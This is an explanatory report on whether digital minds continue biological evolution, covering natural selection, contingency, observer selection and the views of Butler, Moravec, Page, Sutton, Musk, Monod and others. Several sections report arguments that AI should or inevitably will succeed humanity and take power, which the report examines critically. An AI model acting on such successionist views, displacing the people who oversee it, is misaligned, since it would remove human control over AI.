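# Are humans a stepping-stone in evolution? Contingency, direction and the claim that digital minds are a natural continuation of life

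## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some scientists, technologists and philosophers think humans are an intermediate stage in a much larger process. In their view, matter has tended over billions of years to organise itself into more and more intelligent things. On Earth this happened through natural selection, which produced animals that can reason but might easily have produced none. Humans are now building computers that may come to think and feel, and such machines would continue what biology began. They conclude that people should welcome these machines as successors, or at least not stand in their way.

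The "stepping-stone" image has a counterpart in theories of how life began. In 1985 the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals, which keep their arrangement as they grow, gave the first organic molecules a surface to replicate on until they could replicate without it. A World Economic Forum (2015) article raises the question of whether humanity is to machines what clay was to life. In an October 2026 post, which Torres (2026) reproduces in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Elon Musk described humanity as a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

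This report divides the argument into four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The direction claim is that the history of life or the universe tends towards greater intelligence. The contingency claim is that natural selection is only one route to intelligence, and one that could have failed. The continuation claim is that digital minds carry on the process that produced humans. The endorsement claim is that we should welcome whatever continues that process, or at least not resist it.

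Many writers hold only some of these claims. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly regards digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. "Natural" expresses the continuation claim and "desirable" the endorsement claim. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey comes close to the continuation claim without the endorsement claim. His *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes how humans and AI might merge into a new unit of evolution, and warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, the once independent bacteria that now supply our cells with energy. Shapiro (2026) once believed the arguments for replacement. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* calls them compelling but rejects them.

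AI successionism is the view that AI should take over from humanity as its rightful heir. It is narrower than the hope for a posthuman future. Torres (2026) points out in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who want posthumans to replace our species reject successionism because they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

### Natural selection

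Natural selection is change in a population that happens because heritable variants leave different numbers of offspring. Most definitions share three core conditions: individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others (Godfrey-Smith 2007, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*). Parent and offspring need only be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. Darwin's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, was a population of wolves in which those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more long-legged young.

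In a hypothetical population of 1,000 microbes that reproduce by copying themselves, ten carry a variant that helps them digest their food. On average, the carriers leave 11 descendants for every 10 left by the same number of ordinary microbes. After one generation there are 11 carriers and 990 others, which raises the carriers' share from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The ratio of carriers to others grows by a tenth each generation, so after n generations it is 1.1ⁿ ÷ 99. Carriers become the majority in generation 49 and pass 99 per cent in generation 97. This calculation leaves out luck, and ten real microbes might all die in a dry spell before the variant could spread. The variant spreads without any microbe aiming at better digestion or anyone choosing which microbes breed.

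Speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that each reproduce by splitting in two, but one does so faster. If the faster type splits every day and the slower type every second day, after ten days a single founder of the faster type will have 1,024 descendants and a single founder of the slower type will have 32, although individuals of both types have two offspring each.

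Selection can maintain a stable mixture in a population rather than push it in one direction. In organisms that carry two copies of each gene, individuals with two different versions of a gene sometimes do best, and then both versions persist. The three conditions also don't restrict where the variation comes from. Two of Godfrey-Smith's points bear on whether machines can evolve. He allows that variation may be directed rather than random, and he draws no theoretical line between natural selection and a breeder's choices.

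### Chance, contingency and necessity

The word "chance" has several meanings. Pence and Ramsey, who trace its history from Aristotle to Darwin, describe how early modern physics reduced chance to ignorance of causes. The French molecular biologist Jacques Monod thought this account was incomplete.

One meaning is randomness, where nobody can predict the particular outcome. Monod (1972), in *Chance and Necessity*, separates a practical kind from a deeper one. A roulette ball is unpredictable only because no one can spin it precisely enough. A mutation, a change in a DNA sequence, happens at the quantum scale, and Monod took its unpredictability to be part of nature. Random events can still add up to a predictable total. A thousand tosses of a fair coin will almost always give between 450 and 550 heads.

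Chance can also mean the meeting of independent causal chains. In Monod's example, Dr Brown is hurrying to an emergency involving a new patient when Jones, a carpenter mending a nearby roof, drops his hammer, which kills the doctor. Physics explains the hammer's fall and the emergency explains the doctor's route, but neither explains why the two met, and nothing in the story has to be random in the first sense. Monod saw mutation in the same way, because the causes of a copying error in DNA are unconnected to what the altered protein does in the body. He argued that this independence would remain even if physicists one day gave up quantum uncertainty.

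An outcome is contingent if it could easily have failed to happen had earlier events gone differently. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty illustrates the opposite with a marble lying at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that the results of evolution do depend on their starting points. Whales and fish both live without legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis, because selection could work only on the variations their ancestors supplied. Beatty also finds a second idea in Gould, that even identical starting points in identical environments could lead to different results. The first idea doesn't require randomness. If a man killed in an accident would have lived had he left home a minute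 later, his death was contingent even if the laws of physics fixed every step he took.

Necessity contrasts with all three. In this debate an outcome is necessary if physical law and the starting conditions make it certain or nearly so. The marble's resting place is necessary in this sense. Anyone can predict it, it does not depend on two unconnected causal chains crossing, and it is the same for every starting point in the bowl. The word is useful only if the starting conditions are fairly general, such as "a rocky planet with liquid water". If they included the position of every atom, every event in a fully deterministic universe would be necessary. Monod conceded that in a universe like the one the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, where the past determines everything, the hammer was always going to hit the doctor.

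### Purpose and the appearance of design

Teleology explains a thing or process by an end or purpose it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes two ancient versions. Plato thought the purpose of living things came from outside them, from a divine craftsman who made them after eternal models. Aristotle thought it was a principle within each organism that guides its growth towards its mature form.

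Later thinkers in Plato's tradition used the eye as their standard example of design. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley argued that such an instrument must have had a designer. Darwin offered a different account. A patch of light-sensitive skin varies slightly from one animal to the next, and animals with a slightly better patch leave more offspring. Over many generations, the patch can become an eye. The eye looks as if it were made for seeing because ancestors that saw better left more descendants. Its past usefulness explains why it exists, so the account needs neither a planner nor a future goal that acts on the present.

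Philosophers still disagree about whether Darwin eliminated purpose from biology or explained it. The biologist Michael Ghiselin thought Darwin had eliminated teleology. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, argued that selection is a mechanical process that nonetheless produces end-directed structures, and that biologists cannot do without teleological explanations of them. Monod preferred the word "teleonomy" for this purpose-like organisation. The dispute is mostly about organs such as hearts and eyes, and about behaviour. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood leaves open whether evolution as a whole has a purpose.

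### Digital minds

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) used this definition in a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters. Intelligence alone does not meet the definition, because a program could outperform every living mathematician without feeling anything.

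Digital minds might come about in very different ways. An emulation would be a simulation of a particular person's brain, built from a detailed scan. If it worked, it might have that person's memories and character. Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself in response to data or rewards. A large language model learns from an enormous body of human writing, so it takes in a good deal of human culture without copying anyone's brain. Another system might learn from scratch, by trial and error in a simulated world, and get little from humans beyond its design and goals.

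Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey thought brain simulations more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience in principle, with median probabilities of 88 and 70 per cent. But they expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind, giving it a median probability of 50 per cent, against 15 per cent for brain simulation and 20 per cent for no digital mind ever existing. Several cited the slow progress of brain-simulation research. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably overrepresents people who already take digital minds seriously, so the difference between the two kinds is more informative than the level of either figure.

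*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) also suggests that human minds, like all biological minds, occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds. The paper notes that software can be copied quickly and exactly, so a digital population could multiply within a fraction of a human lifetime. Its members could also have pleasures or preferences unlike any that evolution gave to animals.

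### What observers can learn from their own existence

An observer selection effect is the bias that arises because we can only observe a history that produced observers. It matters here because almost all the evidence about life and intelligence comes from one planet, our own.

Suppose a universe has a million Earth-like planets, and life starts either on half of them or on exactly one. The two hypotheses start out equally likely. An astronomer then picks a planet at random and finds life there. The probability of that finding is 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.000001 under the second, so by Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence), the probability that life is common rises from 50 to 99.9998 per cent.

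Suppose instead that the inhabitants of a planet find life on it. They were bound to find it under either hypothesis, since a lifeless planet would have had no one to look. Both likelihoods are 1, so the probability stays at (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5, and they have learned nothing about how common life is. The physicist Brandon Carter first put the reasoning in this form.

Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, objects to Carter's argument. He says that anything we have already observed has a probability of 1, and that by this standard no old evidence could count. Yet three heads in a row are evidence against a coin being fair. If the only alternative is a two-headed coin, and the two were equally likely at the start, the probability that the coin is fair drops to one in nine. The comparison is not exact, because a person tossing a coin could have seen tails, but no one could have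 seen a lifeless Earth from its surface. Whitmire's better example is someone who infers from their own existence that their parents probably did not use contraception. Many people will find that inference reasonable, but whether one's own existence can serve as evidence in this way is disputed. Whitmire's stronger conclusion, that life is almost sure to arise on Earth-like planets, does not depend on the answer, because he sets the starting probability of that hypothesis close to 1. His formula would give a result close to 1 even if the existence of life on Earth carried no information.

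The same bias can affect dates. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, notes that life appeared in the first fifth of the Earth's habitable period and a technological civilisation only in the last fifth. If intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life started early will have observers, so the Earth's early start may not show that life begins easily.

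### Where the disagreements lie

The full cases for and against the stepping-stone argument come next, followed by the detailed disputes. The first dispute is whether a planet like the early Earth was bound to produce life. The next two are whether life, once it existed, was likely to become intelligent, and whether evolution has a direction. Two more are about machines. One is whether the development of AI is itself a form of Darwinian evolution, and the other is what would have to pass from humans to digital minds before those minds could be called a continuation of humans. The last dispute is ethical, over whether the fact that a successor comes next gives us any reason to welcome it.

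## The case that machine minds are the next stage of evolution

Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to steam engines in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Butler, who later became a well-known novelist, was then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand. His letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, "Darwin among the Machines", signed Cellarius, already contains most of the argument that machines will succeed us.

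### Butler's letter

Butler began with how quickly machines had developed. He traced all machinery back to a few simple ancestors, above all the lever, and compared them with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day. Animals and plants had hardly changed in the same time. He also found in machines the patterns that naturalists found in fossils. Watches were getting smaller, for example, and he thought they might one day replace clocks, which would then go extinct like the great reptiles.

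Butler asked what sort of creature would follow humans as the dominant one on Earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that people were making machines more powerful and better able to regulate themselves every day. He thought self-regulation would be to machines what intellect had been to humans.

Steam engines cannot reproduce by themselves, but Butler argued that people do it for them. People build new machines, fuel and mend them, and turn the worn-out ones into parts. He developed the point in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Red clover cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. In the same way, a machine that needs people to multiply can still belong to a line that changes over time.

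Butler expected the machines to treat humans well because they would need human labour. He thought humans would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and might live more comfortably as domestic animals than they had in the wild.

The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against machines. Butler urged everyone who wished humanity well to destroy them all. If readers answered that this was impossible, Butler said, that proved their servitude had already begun.

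It is unclear how seriously Butler meant the letter, which is full of jokes, including one about a fertile marriage between two steam engines. But when reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as mockery of Darwin, he denied in the preface to the second edition that this was his intent. He had also published a second newspaper piece in 1865 that treated machines as extra limbs of the human body. On that account, a person with a spade or a railway is a new kind of human, and machines are not humanity's successors. Later writers have split in the same way, with some seeing machines as a rival species and others seeing them as part of us.

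### Histories with a direction

Butler described a trend in machinery. The claim that machines are the next stage of evolution requires a longer trend, in which life, and perhaps matter, was already developing in a particular direction.

*The Phenomenon of Man*, by the French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, was published in 1955, shortly after his death. Teilhard observed that matter combines into more and more complex arrangements, from atoms to molecules, cells and animals. He believed that all matter has some trace of an inner life, which deepens as the arrangement becomes more complex. Among animals, he traced the growth of the nervous system and its concentration in the head. He thought that in humans, consciousness crossed a threshold and became able to reflect on itself.

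Teilhard next argued that because the Earth's surface is closed and limited, thinking beings could not keep dispersing once they had covered it. They had to press together, trade, and share what they knew. He called the result the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth, much like the layer of living things. He expected it to grow denser and more unified until it reached a final point, Omega, which he identified with God.

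In a 1947 essay, Teilhard counted electronic computers among the things that were giving humanity something like a common brain. He didn't see them as humanity's heirs. He insisted that the union at Omega would make each person more fully themselves, which couldn't happen in a noosphere of machines with no people in it. His version strongly supports the claim that evolution has a direction, but like Butler's idea of machines as extra limbs, it treats machines as extensions of humans rather than their successors.

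The American journalist Robert Wright made a case for direction that does not depend on God or an inner life in matter. His *Nonzero* (1999) takes its title from game theory. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a non-zero-sum game both can gain or both can lose. One of Wright's examples is the Shoshone of the American Great Basin, who lived for much of the year in family groups. When rabbits were plentiful, many families joined under a temporary leader and drove the animals into a net far too large for one family to use.

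Such cooperation spreads because it can leave everyone involved better off. Suppose a family hunting alone catches two rabbits a day, while ten families with a net catch 60. If they share the catch equally, each family gets six rabbits, four more than it would alone. But this works only if the families can communicate and can trust one another not to run off with the catch. Wright argued that writing, money, printing and the telegraph all made such arrangements easier, and made them possible between people further and further apart. Societies that took advantage of this grew stronger, and their neighbours copied them or fell behind. Even war contributed, since people who face a common enemy have a strong reason to cooperate.

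Wright made a similar argument about biology. Genes in the same cell mostly survive or perish together, as do cells in the same body, so selection favours those that cooperate. Competition between species then favours quicker and more flexible behaviour. He concluded that a species with something like human intelligence was very likely to evolve eventually, though not necessarily an ape. He argued against Stephen Jay Gould and rejected one part of the contingency claim, that natural selection could easily have failed to produce intelligence.

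*The God Test* (June 2026) extends Wright's account to AI. Information technology has been central to his history since the invention of writing, so AI continues a process he had already described. But Wright stops short of wanting humans replaced. In *Nonzero* he treated the growth of cooperation as a fact about history that leaves people free to use it well or badly, and he thought life has moral meaning only because some living things are conscious. On that view, a world run by highly intelligent machines without consciousness would continue the trend but have no moral meaning. He discussed these worries with the entrepreneur Dan Faggella in January 2026. Their listed topics were whether it matters if AI is sentient, whether it will have any use for us, and which kinds of succession to avoid (Wright 2026, in *AI After Us*).

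*The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by computer scientists in India, gives the longest history. It describes everything from the Big Bang to machine learning in the language of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time. This mathematics treats each possible state of a system as a point in a space, and the laws of change as a flow that carries the system through that space. Some flows have attractors, which are states that many different starting points lead to. The bottom of John Beatty's bowl is an attractor for the marble.

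Their first example is cosmic inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion in the early universe. In the simplest models a field rolls down a slope while the expansion acts on it as friction. If π is the field's rate of change, H the rate of expansion and V′ the steepness of the slope, then

dπ/dt = −3Hπ − V′.

Suppose two regions begin with different values of π, and H and V′ stay roughly constant. The slope term is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference between their values of π, which shrinks at the rate 3H. By the time distances in the universe have grown by a factor of about 2.7, the difference has fallen by a factor of about 20, so the two regions soon become indistinguishable even if one started fast and the other slow.

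Gravity then does the reverse and enlarges small differences, because a slightly denser region pulls in more matter and becomes denser still. Singh and colleagues then describe the origin of life as the moment when a network of chemical reactions became able to maintain itself, brains as systems that model other systems, and the training of a neural network as a flow downhill across a landscape of errors. Their account ends with artificial learning systems, which they call "a late-stage continuation of the same motifs".

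The paper makes the broadest version of the continuation claim, but the continuity it describes is in mathematical patterns. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature also approaches an attractor, so following such a pattern does not imply that a system will become intelligent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They do not claim to predict anything across all these scales, and they list as an unsolved question whether biological and artificial intelligence together are a typical outcome or "a finely tuned contingency".

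### Moravec's mind children

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, was the first modern scientist to make the whole case at length and welcome its conclusion. He based it on Graham Cairns-Smith's clay hypothesis. Cairns-Smith called the handover from crystals to organic molecules a genetic takeover, and Moravec argued that a second takeover was under way.

Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that for most of the history of life, organisms passed on information only through their genes. Humans then began to pass on a great deal through culture, by speech and later by writing. Culture changes much faster than genes, but so far it has needed human brains and hands to keep it going. Moravec expected that to end once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves. Machines would then take over from genes, as genes took over from clay crystals in Graham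 Cairns-Smith's hypothesis about the origin of life.

Moravec also tried to give a date, which Butler had not. He estimated that the human retina does the equivalent of about a billion calculations a second, based on the computing power a robot needs to detect edges and movement in an image. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but about 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion calculations a second for the whole brain. From the trend in computer prices, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. The estimate concerns raw speed, and it depends heavily on the multiplier, since using either of the original ratios would have changed the answer tenfold.

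Moravec compared the outcome to a family in which our "mind children" would work for us for a while, then leave to seek their fortunes in the universe while we, their elderly parents, faded away. The journalist Webb Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (2026) quotes a 1987 paper in which Moravec imagined machines that would call themselves our descendants and that we could be proud of. Moravec also suggested that individuals could join them by transferring their minds into machines.

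The image of machines as children became common. In 1994 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He thought people owed it to all the creatures that had lived and died during evolution not to let their work go to waste. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war between those who would build godlike machines, whom he called "Cosmists", and those who would try to stop them, whom he called "Terrans".

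Webb Wright traces how such ideas found an audience among Silicon Valley's founders and investors and mixed with transhumanism, the hope of using technology to escape the limits of the body. The two are easy to confuse. When a newspaper columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel in 2025 whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated before saying yes, and the pause got more attention than the answer. He then spoke of people being able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, which is closer to a hope of transforming humans than of replacing them.

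### Page's quarrel with Musk

The best-known defence of succession is one Larry Page made in 2015, during a long argument with Elon Musk about the future of AI. They were at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, California, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page said that digital life was a natural and desirable next step, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form.

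Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being "speciesist", of treating some forms of life as inferior because they are made of silicon instead of carbon. Philosophers use the word in discussing the treatment of animals, and here it shifts the argument from whether digital life is dangerous to whether preferring humans is justified. Page was suggesting that if a machine has a mind as rich as a person's, preferring the person needs a better reason than the material they are made of.

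Musk's version agrees with Tegmark's on the main point. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview he gave to *Tablet* magazine in December 2026, he recalls telling Page that the future must still include humans, not only machine consciousness. When Page called him a speciesist, Musk asked which side Page was on. He says the exchange was the last straw and led him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Neither account comes from Page, and the phrase "natural and desirable" is from Tegmark's summary of his position. The accounts are good evidence that Page argued for succession that night, but weaker evidence of how far he would have taken the idea.

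### Faggella's worthy successor

Page expected free digital minds to turn out well, but Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts a podcast on the subject, does not take that for granted. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future course of life.

He has proposed that such a being would need to be sentient, so that its existence mattered to itself. It would also need what he calls autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", meaning the ability to keep developing new powers and forms, as life has done since the first cells. He often compares humanity to a torch and life to its flame. A torch eventually burns out, and he cares that the flame passes to another torch.

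Faggella's definition makes his endorsement conditional. A machine that killed everyone and felt nothing would lack the first trait, and one that repeated a single task forever would lack the second. He thinks the current race between companies and countries is likely to produce something unworthy, and he favours international coordination to slow it down. He therefore shares a goal with Moravec but supports many of the same policies as people who fear AI. The two traits are also hard to check, since there is no accepted test for whether a machine feels anything.

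### Sutton's argument from inevitability

The most orderly version of the case comes from Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial, error and reward. He presents it in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four premises, all of which he regards as "clear and sure to happen".

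The first is that nobody is in charge of humanity. No government or organisation speaks for everyone, and people disagree about how the world should be run. This rules out the simplest way to prevent succession, which would be for everyone to stop building AI, because if one country or company stops, another can carry on. Webb Wright finds a similar assumption among AI companies that say they must build superintelligence before a hostile state does. Their argument makes sense only if somebody is bound to build it.

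Next, Sutton says that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. This premise is hard to refute because it has no deadline, so no particular failure counts against it. It also doesn't depend on whether Sutton is right about today's large language models. He thinks they mostly imitate people, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

The third premise is that development will not stop at the human level. An earlier exchange in the interview gives this some support. Patel points out that AlphaGo, which defeated the best human players of the board game Go, would lose every game to its successor, AlphaZero. Sutton adds that AlphaZero improved by giving up human knowledge and learning only from play. In Go, at least, the best human play was far from the limit. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of what people use their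 intelligence for.

Finally, Sutton holds that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. The argument depends on this step because the earlier premises imply only that superintelligent machines will exist, and those machines could still be people's tools. Sutton doesn't defend the step in the interview. Others usually defend it by analogy with humans, who dominate stronger and faster animals because they are cleverer.

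He concludes from these premises that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. The second option makes this conclusion broad enough to include a world governed by people with computers linked to their brains, which many opponents of replacement would not object to. Calling succession "inevitable" also requires great confidence in each premise. A reader who gave each of the four premises a probability of 90 per cent, assuming the ones before it, would put the conclusion at 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The section on whether to welcome succession covers criticisms of the premises themselves.

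Sutton does not think inevitability settles how we should feel. He says good and bad outcomes are both possible, then gives reasons for being positive. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building a mind would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. He also warns against entitlement, the idea that the future must always suit us because our species was here first.

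Sutton's grandest reason is a history of the universe in four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets where life could arise, and life is now producing designed things. He sees the latest change as a move from replication to design. Plants and animals multiply without needing to understand how they work, just as parents can have a child without knowing how a brain works. An engineer who understands a mind could change it deliberately, and much faster. If such minds went on to design others, he says, intelligence might no longer need to replicate. He thinks we should be proud to bring this about.

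Patel doubts that people understand these new minds as well as Sutton's contrast requires, calling them "entities we don't fully understand". His doubt is reasonable for current systems, because engineers design the procedure that trains a neural network, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. In that respect, a trained network is more like a child than a bridge. Sutton's fourth stage describes the AI he hopes for better than the AI that exists.

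The two men also disagree about what would follow if AIs were our offspring. Sutton says we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. He finds it strange that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. Patel accepts all four premises of the argument but is not reassured. He says that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He would rather give AI sound values, as parents try to do for their children.

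Sutton partly agrees. He doubts that there are universal values to teach, and he points out that most people have never had much control over atom bombs or governments. But he also says that any change should be voluntary, which he calls a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his first premise, because if nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf.

### Musk's bootloader

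Musk, who quarrelled with Page over human survival, has since adopted a phrase that sounds like Page's view. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was increasingly probable that they were. In April 2025 he repeated the idea without saying he hoped it was wrong. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay that sets the two posts side by side, notes that a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up, though the program has nothing more to do.

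The essay makes a sympathetic case for accepting that role. It compares humans to a finch's beak, whose purpose is to crack nuts although nobody designed it, and suggests that humanity's purpose might be to build superintelligence. It also argues that a superintelligence descended from language models would owe something to almost everyone who ever wrote anything down, because those models are trained on text ranging from novels to comments on internet forums.

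The comparison with the beak does not work. Finches have strong beaks because their ancestors cracked nuts with them and left more young. No human ancestor left more children by building a superintelligence, so selection cannot have given us that purpose. At most, building one may be the most consequential thing people do. The argument from human writing is better, and it doesn't depend on humans having a purpose.

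On 5 October 2026 Musk used the phrase again, this time with approval, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast an old warning as a possible success while still warning about the dangers of AI. Torres reproduces several alarmed replies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally thrown away his mask. Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that people were building a successor species.

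The post does not settle the matter. It describes a good outcome for the bootloader, and a bootloader's work ends when the main system starts, which favours the critics. But it leaves unclear whether any people remain to see the stars colonised.

Musk's interviews from the same year are clearer. In July he told *The Economist* that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, according to *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026). In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people could not expect to control machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. According to a Chinese translation of that interview, also published as Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expected such machines to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which we mostly watch from a distance. As a safeguard, he proposed making AI so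 curious about the universe that it would find human civilisation worth keeping.

In December, *Tablet*'s interviewer asked Musk whether being a bootloader would be a tragedy or a law of nature. By Huxiu's account, Musk predicted that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, but denied that humans should therefore give way to it. He said that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, while humans have proved resilient on Earth, so humanity should remain as a final safeguard. He most likes the future in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after a flourishing human population.

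Judging by these statements, he expects humans to lose control and can accept that as long as they survive. He gave the December interview after the criticism, so he may have been softening his position. But he had been telling the story of his break with Page, and of his own loyalty to the human side, for years before that. His condition that humans survive will offer little comfort to anyone who thinks freedom matters as much as survival, since humans could survive as the chimpanzees in the reserve do, without being free.

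### Who accepts which claim

Everyone in the table except Butler and Teilhard accepts that machines could be a second route to intelligence, though Butler did imagine it. The contingency column therefore shows only whether each author thinks natural selection, the first route, could have failed to produce intelligence.

| Author | Direction claim | Contingency claim | Continuation claim | Endorsement claim |
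|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | For machines | No stated view | Yes | No, he calls for their destruction |
| Teilhard | Yes | No | Only as part of human thought | Welcomes a human union, not machine heirs |
| Robert Wright | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Singh and colleagues | In part | Left open | Yes | No stated view |
| Moravec | Yes | No stated view | Yes | Yes |
| Page, as Tegmark reports him | Implied | No stated view | Yes | Yes |
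| Faggella | Yes | No stated view | Yes | Only for a worthy successor |
| Sutton | Yes | No stated view | Yes | Mostly, if change is voluntary |
| Musk | No stated view | No stated view | Yes | Only if humans survive |

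## The case that the universe has no purpose for humans or machines

Monod's *Chance and Necessity* (1970) makes the most developed case against the idea that the universe was heading towards us. Although most of the book is a dense account of molecular biology, only the French translation of *Love Story* outsold it that year, according to Miles's *Jacques Monod and the Cure of Souls* (1974). Humanist philosophers reach a similar conclusion without relying on biology, arguing that human lives matter whether or not they have a part in a cosmic story.

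### How accidents produce purposeful creatures

Scientists don't explain events by the purposes they serve. A stone falls because of gravity, not in order to reach the ground. Monod called this rule the postulate of objectivity, and he started from the puzzle that living things plainly do act towards ends. François Jacob, who shared a Nobel Prize with Monod for work on how bacteria control their genes, said the dream of every cell was to become two cells.

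Monod accepted that this purpose-like organisation, or teleonomy, is real. He listed two other properties of living things. They build themselves from internal instructions, whereas a car gets its shape from outside tools. They also pass on their structure almost unchanged from one generation to the next, which he called invariance.

The argument then depends on whether teleonomy or invariance came first. If teleonomy did, some purpose was at work in nature before there were organisms. Monod answered that invariance came first. A molecule that copies itself needs no purpose, but once it exists, natural selection can produce teleonomy.

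He traced this through the chemistry of proteins. A protein acts on molecules that fit its shape, which depends on the order of the amino acids in its chain. DNA determines that order. Some proteins also change shape when another molecule attaches at a separate site, and this switches their activity on or off. The second molecule need not resemble the one the protein acts on, so almost any signal could come to control almost any reaction. The laws of chemistry did not determine which controls living things would have.

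Monod's explanation ultimately rests on the order of the amino acids in proteins, and he found no rule in that order. He said that someone who knew 199 of the amino acids in a protein of 200 could not work out the last one. That is no longer quite right, because programs trained on millions of protein sequences can predict a missing amino acid much better than chance. But the patterns they use come largely from shared ancestry and selection, so they don't reveal a plan that existed beforehand.

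New DNA sequences come from copying errors. One pair of chemical letters can replace another, a few pairs can be lost or added, or a longer stretch can be duplicated or reversed. Monod called DNA a conservatory "where the noise is preserved along with the music". Random disturbance gradually destroys the structure of a stone or a machine, but something that copies itself also copies the disturbance.

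Selection then takes over, in what Monod called "a domain of very demanding conditions from which chance is banned" (quoted in Roberts, *The Anthropomorphic Illusion*). A mutation has to work inside a body that already functions, and many fail immediately. Monod overstates the absence of chance, since even a useful mutation can disappear through bad luck, but selection is regular enough to produce long trends. Animals can start such trends by their own behaviour. In one of Monod's examples, fish that crawled onto land put their descendants where stronger limbs were an advantage. Similarly, early humans who first used symbols created conditions that favoured brains better suited to using them.

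The first act of copying is the one event that selection can't explain, because selection had nothing to work on before then. In an imaginary dialogue Miles wrote, Monod remembers reading about Aladdin as a boy and thinking he would need only one wish, that all his wishes should come true. The first self-copying molecule was nature's version of that wish. Monod thought the molecule had been extremely unlikely to form, although it had to form only once. The biochemist Christian de Duve thought its formation was close to inevitable. The next section covers this dispute.

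### The pebble

Monod concluded in *Chance and Necessity* that life is compatible with the laws of physics but cannot be deduced from them. He compared life to a pebble in his hand. Physics does not predict that the pebble's exact arrangement of atoms will exist, and no one considers this a flaw in physics. The pebble, he wrote, is "under no obligation to exist; but it has the right to". He said that people accept this about pebbles but want to think of themselves as inevitable.

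Monod's comparison with a pebble can't establish his claim that living things are unpredictable even as a class. Physics doesn't predict this particular pebble, but together with some geology it does predict that there will be pebbles. Monod knew the difference between predicting an object and predicting its class.

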